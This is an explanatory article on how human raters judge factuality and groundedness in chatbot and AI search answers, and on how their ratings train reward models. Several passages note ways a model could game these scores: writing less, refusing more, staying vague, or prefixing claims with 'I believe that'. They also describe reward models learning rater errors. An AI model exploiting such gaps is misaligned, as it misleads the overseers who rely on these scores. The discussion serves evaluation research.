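# Human ratings of factuality and groundedness in training and evaluating chatbots and AI search summaries

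## What do factuality and groundedness mean, and who rates them?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sometimes make false statements. The companies that build them pay people, called raters, to read samples of the answers and score them according to written guidelines. Two of the qualities they score are factuality and groundedness. Factuality is whether an answer's statements are true. Groundedness is whether the sources that the answer cites, or that the model received with the question, support those statements, whether or not the statements are true. Companies use the scores to train their models and to check products such as AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that Google places above its search results.

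In a side-by-side comparison, a rater might see a question about when Bob Marley's house in Kingston became a museum, with answers from two models beneath it. One answer gives 1986 and the other 1987, and each includes links to web pages. The rater has to pick the better answer. Contractors who compared Gemini with Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 had up to 30 minutes for each prompt, according to Techzine, which drew on correspondence that the news site TechCrunch had seen. A Google rater told the Guardian in September 2025 that the job was to judge whether an answer is true and whether it cites accurate sources.

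A rater can judge groundedness by reading the linked pages, but may have to look elsewhere to judge factuality. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. A rater who reads only the linked pages might never find that report.

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so many rating schemes break answers into claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own, usually a sentence or part of one.

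Some researchers write "faithfulness" or "attribution" where others write "groundedness", and the definitions differ in ways that change the scores. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, defines groundedness as the percentage of responses making claims about the external world whose claims can be supported by authoritative outside sources. A response could pass without citing anything, so the Google researchers measured citation separately. LaMDA scored 73.2% on groundedness and 65% on citation. Google now uses the term differently. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* reproduces a company document from November 2026 in which "grounding" covers support from both the material the model used and the pages it links to, which may differ.

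*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) is one of the few papers to define faithfulness and factuality side by side. Under its definitions, an answer loses marks for faithfulness if it contradicts the supplied material or can't be verified from it. It loses marks for factuality only if it conflicts with established knowledge. A claim that no one can confirm or refute would therefore fail on faithfulness but pass on factuality.

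### The four combinations

An answer can be both true and supported. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and supported this by quoting an article that debunks the popular belief that we use a tenth.

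An answer can be true but unsupported by the source it cites. For example, a model might correctly state the year the Marley museum opened but link only to the Facebook page of Marley's daughter Cedella, who posted photographs of a visit without giving the opening date.

An answer can be false even when a source supports it. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship he had invented, and ranked himself first. According to The Star, he searched Google a day later for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and the results put him first because of his supposed win in South Dakota. His blog post supported that answer and was the only evidence for it.

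Finally, an answer can be both false and unsupported. One AI Overview responded to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame with the false claim that there was no record of his induction. It linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, which lists him as an inductee.

Ma's case is a misreading of a good source, but a model can also add material that no source contains. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for questions about places, separates these failures by scoring each claim once for whether it could have come from the supplied text and once for whether it is correct. A model may be good at using the supplied text and bad at recalling facts, or the reverse, and a single score for the whole answer would not show which.

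Real answers do not always fit into one of the four categories. Google's actual Overview for the Marley question gave 1987. Of its three links, the Facebook page had no date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. Raters will disagree about whether the Wikipedia page supports 1987 unless their guidelines cover a source that gives conflicting answers.

The AI startup Oumi, which tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times, found that factuality improved while groundedness got worse, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other. Oumi checked 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not completely support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi rated only 39% of the later overviews fully trustworthy.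 Google objected that the benchmark behind the test contains wrong answers, but that would affect the accuracy figures more than the support figures. A better reason for caution is that Oumi used an AI system to do the checking, and that system makes mistakes too.

The unit counted also affects the results a good deal. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. That is far lower than 56%, but the 56% is a share of answers, and a single unsupported claim keeps an answer from being fully supported. If an answer makes seven claims and each has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.89⁷, or about 56%. The two audits used different methods and the close match is surely luck, but the arithmetic shows that the two figures need not conflict.

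### The "according to" test

Groundedness needs a test that different people can apply in the same way. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offered one under the name "Attributable to Identified Sources". Take a statement *s*, which a system makes at some point in a conversation, and a set of source passages *P*. The statement passes if four conditions hold:

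1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can tell what *s* means in its context.
3. Written out in full, *s* is a declarative sentence that makes sense on its own once the reader knows the date.
4. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", with the written-out version standing in for *s*.

The second and third conditions are there because a chatbot's reply can depend on earlier turns for its meaning. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a user who asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25 years old. No source could support that sentence on its own, since "he" could be anyone. The full claim, which linguists call an explicature, is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Suppose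 a Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age at the time. The claim still passes, because his age follows from the dates and it is fair to write "according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25."

Raters apply the test in two stages. They first see the output and the earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they understand everything in the output. If they do, they then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information. The source is hidden at first because people who can see it tend to use it to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding it kept raters strict. In the second stage, a single unsupported part, misleading wording or a slightly altered detail is enough to fail the whole output.

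Raters still have to use judgement. Suppose a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and an answer puts the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. This leaves open how much background knowledge a rater may use. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example, took the majority view, and accepted that differences in culture and expertise would remain.

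Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test. They treat the source as given and leave its reliability to a separate measure of source quality. This makes rating manageable, because a rater can compare two texts without researching the subject. But Germain's claim to a hot-dog title passes easily, because he wrote in his blog post that he won. Thoppilan and colleagues also conceded that grounding LaMDA's statements in sources does not guarantee accuracy, though it lets a reader judge a statement by the reliability of its source.

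Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer as supported only if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and not to if they happened to know it was false. These guidelines should often have ruled out false answers with good quotations, but raters often accepted them. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer "supported".

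The DeepMind team measured the gap between groundedness and factuality on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to lead models to repeat falsehoods. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations marked 59.3% as both plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the same answers, without quotations, to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked 22.2% as truthful and informative. Because the questions are adversarial, the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones. Part of the gap arises because hardly anyone publishes a page stating, for example, that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little true material to quote.

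### Who the raters are

Crowd workers take on small paid tasks, often with little training. Thoppilan and colleagues used them throughout their work on LaMDA. In the groundedness evaluation, three crowd workers labelled each response, and the majority decided. When the team collected training data, if three workers all said they knew a claim to be true, it counted as common knowledge and nobody looked it up. This saves time but can let a widely shared misconception through. The researchers warned that the crowd workers who wrote answers for comparison with LaMDA's had neither extensive training nor much incentive to do well.

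Companies with products on the market rely heavily on contractors. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters in the United States for Google's AI products, some supplied by staffing agencies. Google does not publish a total, but a union organiser estimates that there are as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms. Some GlobalLogic raters are generalists, while others, called "super raters", usually hold a master's or doctoral degree and earn more per hour. One of the first 25 super raters had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade.

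Fraizer reports that the specialists do the same kind of work as the other group, so they may be given prompts outside their field. A degree in one subject is little help with a prompt in another, and guidelines can let raters skip such prompts. GlobalLogic's guidelines once let raters do so if they lacked critical expertise in, say, coding or mathematics, but Google reportedly withdrew the option, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

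Research teams sometimes train a small group instead. Rashkin and colleagues worked with nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none of whom had a background in linguistics. The annotators began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote a reason for every rating. The researchers read the reasons, looked for common errors and revised the guidelines.

Researchers also rate answers themselves, usually only a few, to set the standard for other raters. Menick and colleagues first gave contractors items that the team had already judged, and kept those who agreed with the team at least 85% of the time about which answer was better. They too called these contractors "super raters", though they did not select them for their degrees. Raters chosen this way share the researchers' judgement and probably their oversights. The DeepMind team had not considered slogans and satire when it prepared its data,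 and its quality checks did not catch errors like the Red Bull one.

### From ratings to a trained model

Engineers first train a language model, without any ratings, to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, 1.56 trillion words in LaMDA's case. The resulting model writes plausibly on almost any subject but is not reliably right. In the DeepMind project, raters then judged answers from the current model, and the researchers trained the model further on the ones raters approved. Next, they trained a reward model, a second model that learns from raters' past choices to predict how people would score a new answer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No person reads most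 of the answers in that last step, so if raters have been accepting "wings", the reward model will probably score it highly too. Menick and colleagues completed the whole cycle four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations, collecting new ratings each time.

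## How does a rater score an answer and its citations?

Companies and researchers ask raters for four main kinds of judgement: a choice between two answers, a score for a whole answer, a label for each sentence, and a label for each claim. Judging smaller pieces takes longer but shows more precisely where an answer goes wrong. Many rating tasks combine these kinds of judgement.

### Scoring and comparing whole answers

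*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how raters scored answers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. A rater gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked the four to nine answers to the prompt, with ties for answers of similar quality. Ranking is efficient because a rater who ranks nine answers in effect makes 36 side-by-side comparisons.

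For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful answer had to be accurate and not misleading, and a summary could not add details that weren't in the original text, so "truthful" covered both factuality and groundedness. Answers also had to correct false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer had to say that she never did, not that the reason was unclear.

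When evaluating answers, raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. They could prefer the less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and if the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. But when raters labelled the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, so the preferred answer in a given pair could differ between training and evaluation.

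Apple's more recent rules resemble OpenAI's. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document for people who rate a digital assistant's replies. Apple had not answered the outlet's request for comment. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* dates this version to January 2025 and reports no huge changes from a September 2024 version.

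Apple's raters score truthfulness on a three-point scale. An answer is "truthful" if everything in it is correct, "partially truthful" if the main answer is right but a supporting detail is wrong, and "not truthful" if key facts are wrong or invented. If the user supplied a passage to work from, the answer must use only that passage, and a correct fact from elsewhere makes it "not truthful". Someone who sees only the label can't tell whether the answer was false or included correct facts from outside the passage.

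The raters also give a satisfaction score, and the rating software rejects "highly satisfying" for any answer that isn't fully truthful. They then compare two answers on a scale from "same" to "much better". Search Engine Land reports that truthful and safe answers should always outrank misleading or harmful ones, but that an emotionally aware reply might outrank a perfectly accurate one. These instructions are compatible if both replies are truthful, though a hurried rater could easily read the second as permission to favour warmth over accuracy.

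A rating for a whole answer, such as 5 out of 7, doesn't show which sentence is false, and a side-by-side choice doesn't show that either answer is true. A rater who preferred the 1986 answer about the Marley museum might have checked the date or might have liked the layout, and the recorded choice would be the same. Side-by-side comparison can also be slow, as the half-hour limit for comparing Gemini with Claude suggests.

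### A label for each sentence

Tests of groundedness often have raters label each sentence of an answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trained assessors compare each sentence with the document it cites. They choose "full support" if the document backs all of the information in the sentence, "partial support" if it backs only some, and "no support" if it backs none.

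In one example, a sentence in the answer states that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers continues to resonate, though racial inequality remains a concern. The cited document mentions his entry into baseball, and the sentence gets "partial support". To save time, assessors judge only the first document that a sentence cites. A sentence with no citation automatically gets "no support".

Because the task is to compare two texts, some researchers forbid outside help. The two annotators in *ragR* (2026), a paper on a software package for testing such systems, could not search the web, use AI tools or draw on their own knowledge of the subject. Under these rules, an annotator must mark a statement as supported if the supplied text contains it, even if they know it is false.

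Sentence labels are weakest in the middle category, "partial support", which can mean that one minor detail lacks support or that nearly everything does. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their test mixed supported and unsupported information. Upadhyay and colleagues give such a sentence half a point. Another TREC evaluation, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), gives it no points because the label doesn't identify which information lacks support.

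### A label for each claim

Min and colleagues avoided partial support by splitting sentences until each piece was either supported or not. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and scored them in five steps:

1. **Split.** A model proposes a list of short claims for each sentence, and a person corrects the list. The people in this study split some of the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%.
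2. **Set aside what doesn't belong.** A second person, a freelance fact-checker, marks a claim as "irrelevant" if it has nothing to do with the request, or if it only elaborates on an earlier claim that turned out to be unsupported.
3. **Look up.** The fact-checker searches English Wikipedia for each remaining claim, without using other sources or personal knowledge.
4. **Label.** A claim is "supported" if Wikipedia shows it to be correct. Otherwise it is "not supported", whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
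5. **Average.** An answer's score is its supported claims divided by all of its claims. A model's score is the average over the answers it gave, leaving out refusals.

One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia listed three television shows in which she had supposedly appeared, and it contained eight claims. The fact-checker found support for four, including that she appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a television show. The two claims that she appeared in the other shows had no support, which made the last two claims, that those are television shows, irrelevant. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, but would score zero under a strict label for the whole sentence.

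A model's score depends on how irrelevant claims are counted. Of ChatGPT's results, 50.0% were supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the remaining 14.2% were refusals. The published score of 58.3% (50.0 divided by 85.8) excludes refusals but counts irrelevant claims against the model. Excluding those claims too would have raised the score to 64.5%. Claims that nobody could verify were labelled "not supported", so they also lowered the score. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later method, extracts only verifiable claims, partly because Min and colleagues had designed their claim splitting for biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact.

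InstructGPT scored 42.5% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems are now several generations old, but researchers still use the procedure, as in *OpenFActScore* (2025).

Labeling claims is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and checking three of them took around 25 minutes. Longer answers take more work. In *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical 14-sentence answer contains 23 claims, and each needs its own search and verdict.

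The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims, and there is no natural place to stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. Someone could split this into one claim for each state, or go further and extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists", and each trivially true claim raises the average. Research on whether splitting makes checking more accurate has had mixed results, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking.

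Even with a sensible split, every claim has the same weight, so a wrong date of birth lowers the score no more than a wrong minor film role. The score also doesn't fall when an answer leaves something out. One biography of Mary I of England scores well even though it describes her exclusion from the succession but omits how she got back into it and became queen. A model can raise its score by writing less or refusing more often, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims beside the score.

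FActScore measures groundedness in Wikipedia and uses it as a stand-in for factuality. The researchers searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. The gap between groundedness in Wikipedia and factuality is probably smaller for well-known people.

### Citation recall and citation precision

FActScore's raters look for evidence themselves. When an answer includes links, raters can instead check whether the linked pages support it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures of this support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's checkable statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help support the statement they are attached to.

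Recall and precision each detect a problem that the other misses. An answer that cited a huge number of pages after every sentence would have high recall, even though most of the links would be useless. If an answer had ten sentences and only one link, and that link supported its sentence, precision would be perfect even though the other nine sentences had no source.

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement, because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim. For recall, raters apply the "according to" test to all of a statement's citations together. For precision, they judge every citation separately, as full, partial or no support. A citation that fully supports its statement counts. One that partly supports it counts only if the citations together support the whole statement and none of them does so alone. If *T*<sub>fs</sub> is the number of citations that count for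 full support, *T*<sub>ps</sub> the number that count for partial support, and *N* the total number of citations, then

citation precision = (*T*<sub>fs</sub> + *T*<sub>ps</sub>) / *N*.

The rule for partial support is meant for sentences such as "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels." If one page supports the claim about cardiovascular health and another supports the claim about cholesterol, neither supports the whole sentence, but together they do. A model that combines the two sources has cited them properly.

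Suppose an answer has five checkable statements and six links:

| Statement | True? | Links | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Yes | One that supports it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| S2 | Yes | Two that support it jointly | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| S3 | Yes | One irrelevant | No | 0 of 1 |
| S4 | Yes | None | No | None to count |
| S5 | No | One that states it, one irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
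| **Total** | **4 of 5 (80%)** | **6** | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **4 of 6 (67%)** |

The false statement, S5, raises citation recall because a web page contains the same error. S3 and S4 lower recall although they are true. Only S1 and S2, 40% of the answer, are both true and supported, and a reader can't work out that share from the three totals.

Other scoring rules give the same answer very different marks. In the RAGTIME evaluation, a sentence passes only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. S2 fails because its links support it only in combination, and S5 fails because one of its links is irrelevant. Only S1 passes, so the answer scores 20%. Under the rules that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, assessors look only at the first link. S1 earns one point and S2 earns half a point. S5 earns one point if its supporting link comes first and nothing if the irrelevant link does.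 Recall is therefore 50% or 30%, depending on the order of S5's links.

Raters may also read only part of a source. In *MedCite* (2025), which applies citation recall and precision to medical answers, annotators read only the abstracts of the cited articles. A statement supported only in the body of an article would therefore count as unsupported.

### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

Liu and colleagues used their measures to test four search engines that wrote answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023, they collected answers to 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. They also submitted new questions from a Reddit forum as soon as people posted them, so that no engine could copy replies from the original thread.

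The team recruited 34 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work, after a trial on five answers. A rater first saw the answer without its links and scored its fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5. Next, the rater removed any sentence that needed no citation, such as a question to the user. The rater then opened the links and judged them, copying out the passages that supported each statement. Raters spent about four minutes on each answer with citations and earned $1 for it.

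| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

On average, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and a quarter of the citations didn't help support their sentences. YouChat, which rarely cited anything, lowers the average recall considerably; the other three products average 65%. Recall also varied with the question, falling to 44.3% on the All Souls essays, for which few web pages offer a direct answer. These figures describe products from early 2023 and don't show how their successors perform now. Liu and colleagues also did not try to measure how many statements were true.

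The best-known finding is that the engines whose answers seemed most useful had the least precise citations. Bing Chat ranked last for usefulness and first for precision, and YouChat ranked the opposite way. The researchers report a correlation of −0.96 between the two measures, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It seems to rest on just four data points, since the four engines' averages give the same −0.96, and the usefulness scores differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. It doesn't establish that, within one engine, the answers people like better have worse citations. Liu and colleagues write as if it did when they conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations.

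Their explanation is still plausible. Engines that copied more closely from their sources had higher precision, because a copied sentence almost always has support on the page it came from. But a copied sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which the links supported but which were little use as an answer. An engine that copies less closely can address the question more directly, but it is more likely to say something its sources don't support. Raters could not penalise unsupported statements when they scored usefulness, because they had not yet seen the links.

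### Hard cases

All of these methods assume that a rater can tell what a statement means and whether the evidence settles it. Opinions make this difficult. Liu and colleagues wanted a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "Thanksgiving dinners usually taste bad". They exempted questions, commands, hypothetical situations and the speaker's own beliefs. Under their rules, "The moon landing was staged" needs a citation but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" doesn't, so a model could keep a false claim from being counted by putting "I believe that" in front of it.

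Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators marked only sentences that someone could objectively verify, which ruled out advice, speculation and interpretation. Min and colleagues, by contrast, accepted a subjective claim if it was reasonable given what Wikipedia contains. For example, they accepted the claim that *Parasite* was an actor's "breakthrough" if the film was among the important ones in his career, but not if others clearly mattered more. They rejected the claim that someone had a "friendly and down-to-earth personality" unless Wikipedia described something similar.

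Opinions are easier to rate when the answer attributes them to someone. PerplexityAI stated as fact a Guardian writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which it had taken from Wikipedia, and a fact-checker marked it as not supported. If the answer had named the writer, the fact-checker would only have had to confirm that he wrote the praise.

Raters can't check vague statements. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's data included the claim that many archaeological discoveries in the 21st century had changed our understanding of human history, without naming any. Claimify, their AI system for extracting claims, drops such sentences. It trims others. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a description of a neutron star's "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the number. It also drops any sentence with two possible readings if the context doesn't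 make clear which is meant. This saves raters from guessing, but if the dropped sentences don't count, a model can improve its score by being vague.

Splitting can also make a clear sentence vague. Suppose an answer says that, in a podcast on electric vehicles, the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. If this is reduced to the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", a rater could find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. Metropolitansky and Larson's remedy is to restore the missing context and see whether the verdict changes. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators could see the original sentence beside each claim and tick a box if splitting had distorted it. They had other boxes for a poor source and for "I'm Uncertain".

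Some facts change with time. One answer predicted that solar might become the main source of American electricity "10 years from now", but a rater can't tell which year that is without knowing when the model wrote it. The claim that the cricketer Jack Leach is a member of the England Test team can be true when the model writes it and false by the time a rater checks it. A rater who consults the current web page would then mark a correct answer wrong. Guidelines can prevent this by specifying which date to judge by and, ideally, supplying a saved copy of the source. When Min and colleagues automated their method, they used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, around the time their human raters finished.

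Sources can also conflict. Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. FActScore has no label for such conflicts because its definition assumes that the source never contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues gave raters two extra options, one for a page that both supports and refutes a statement and one for citations that contradict each other. The first would fit the Wikipedia article that dates the Marley museum to both 1986 and 1987. Recording the conflict may be enough to rate groundedness, but a factuality rater still has to decide which date to believe.

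The hardest errors to catch are misleading omissions, where every claim is true. Min and colleagues have a rule for simple cases. If an answer says that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced without going on to say that they remarried, the fact-checker should mark the divorce claim "not supported". Because the source confirms the divorce, the rule works only if the fact-checker already knows about the remarriage or happens to read about it.

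Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a failure this rule would miss. They asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was a swimmer, born in 1936, who died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name, and the death year to another Dick Hanley, who worked in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore, although it describes a man who never existed. Citation recall has the same flaw, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

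Chiang and Lee's solution was to group the claims by person before checking them. Annotators read the biography without consulting anything else and decide how many people it seems to describe. They match each apparent person to one Wikipedia page and check all the claims about that person against that page alone. A biography of the explorer John Hemming that combined claims about three men scored 71% instead of 100%. For two of the models they tested, the average score from human annotators was 8% to 16% lower than under the original method.

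Grouping catches confusion between people with the same name, but it would not catch the problem in the Taylor and Burton answer. Every claim there is about the right people, yet a reader will assume something false. *SoK* treats this as a limit of methods that check statements one by one, since splitting an answer can keep every part true and still lose what the whole implied.

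## How do ratings become a training signal?

Engineers can train a model directly on answers that raters approved or corrected. They can also train a reward model on raters' choices between answers, then use its scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model further. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried both uses of a reward model on WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searches the web through a text-only browser, saves quotations from the pages it visits, and writes an answer that cites them. They had first trained WebGPT on people's demonstrations.

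### Training on approved and corrected answers

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers continue the model's word-prediction training on approved answers. This makes the model more likely to write similar answers.

When Menick and colleagues began work on GopherCite, they knew of no good collection of answers with quotations, so they showed the original Gopher model a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidates. Contractors judged whether each one was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported" by its quotation. The researchers kept about 5,000 good answers and trained the model on them only briefly, so that it would keep its general abilities. The largest model then quoted its sources word for word about 75% of the time, even when nothing forced it to. But its first answer to a short factual question was both plausible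 and supported only 50.4% of the time. Imitation seems to have taught the model to copy quotations more reliably than it taught the model to give plausible, supported answers.

Raters can also correct answers. Thoppilan and colleagues asked crowd workers to look up claims in LaMDA's replies, record their search queries, and rewrite the replies to match what they found, with links. LaMDA learned from these corrections when to search and how to revise a draft. One draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had helped inspire the artist Miró, who was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, linking to a museum page about her.

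A correction contains more information than an approval because it shows what the model should have written. But a model that only imitates people is unlikely to write better answers than they do. WebGPT learned to browse by copying people who used the same browser to answer questions. Nakano and colleagues argue that imitation alone would not normally lead raters to prefer WebGPT's answers over those people's answers more than half the time. Comparisons between answers can teach a model more, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

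### Turning choices into scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number. Its training data contain no correct numbers, only records of which answer a rater picked. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B for the same prompt. *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores two points higher.

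For each comparison, the training software calculates the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer scored two points higher than the other, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scored two points lower, the penalty is 2.13. The software then adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns which features of an answer tend to go with being chosen.

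Nakano and colleagues let raters call a tie and counted it as half a win for each answer, which pushes the reward model to give the two answers similar scores. In InstructGPT's rankings, each answer appeared in several comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the OpenAI team shuffled these comparisons together, the reward model fitted the training data too closely after a single pass. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking at once.

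The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. A score therefore doesn't measure truth: if both answers are false, a rater may still pick one, and the reward model learns to score it higher. DeepMind's researchers tried to give the scores some absolute meaning. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict whether raters had marked an answer as both plausible and supported. For a later chatbot, Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues let raters flag sets in which every reply was poor, and pushed the scores of those replies below zero (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

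A reward model also can't learn to detect problems that raters had no chance to see. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation that the raters read, not the page it came from. If the rest of the page contradicted the quotation, neither the raters nor the reward model would detect it.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters who trained them 72.4% of the time, about as often as two of those raters agreed with each other (72.6%). The models predicted other raters' choices 69.6% of the time. More data improves accuracy slowly; for WebGPT's reward model, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 percentage points.

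### What random error does

The formula also shows what happens when raters make random mistakes. Imagine many pairs of answers that differ only in that A is true and B is false. If half of the raters find out which is true and the other half toss a coin, A wins 75% of the comparisons. Call A's share of the wins *p*, and the reward model's predicted probability of a win for A *P*. The average penalty is

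−*p* ln *P* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *P*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is smallest when *P* equals *p*, so training pushes the prediction towards the raters' actual record, mistakes included. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between the scores gives

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

When raters pick the true answer 75% of the time, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If only a fifth of raters find out which answer is true and the rest guess, they pick it 60% of the time, and the gap shrinks to ln 1.5, or 0.41. The true answer still scores higher, but the training signal is much weaker.

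A weak signal needs more data. If raters favour one answer 60% of the time, it takes about eight times as many comparisons to establish which answer they favour as it would at 75%, with the same confidence. Other preferences can also outweigh a weak signal more easily. Suppose raters like detail, and extra detail adds half a point to an answer's score. The score gap between a true answer and a false one is 1.10 at 75% and 0.41 at 60%. If only the false answer has the extra detail, the true answer still wins by 0.60 in the first case but loses by 0.09 in the second.

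WebGPT quotes its sources partly to make its answers easier for raters to check. Checking a technical claim from scratch is hard even with a search engine, but raters can follow a clear procedure for checking it against a quotation. According to Nakano and colleagues, this makes raters agree more often, so the model learns more from the same number of comparisons.

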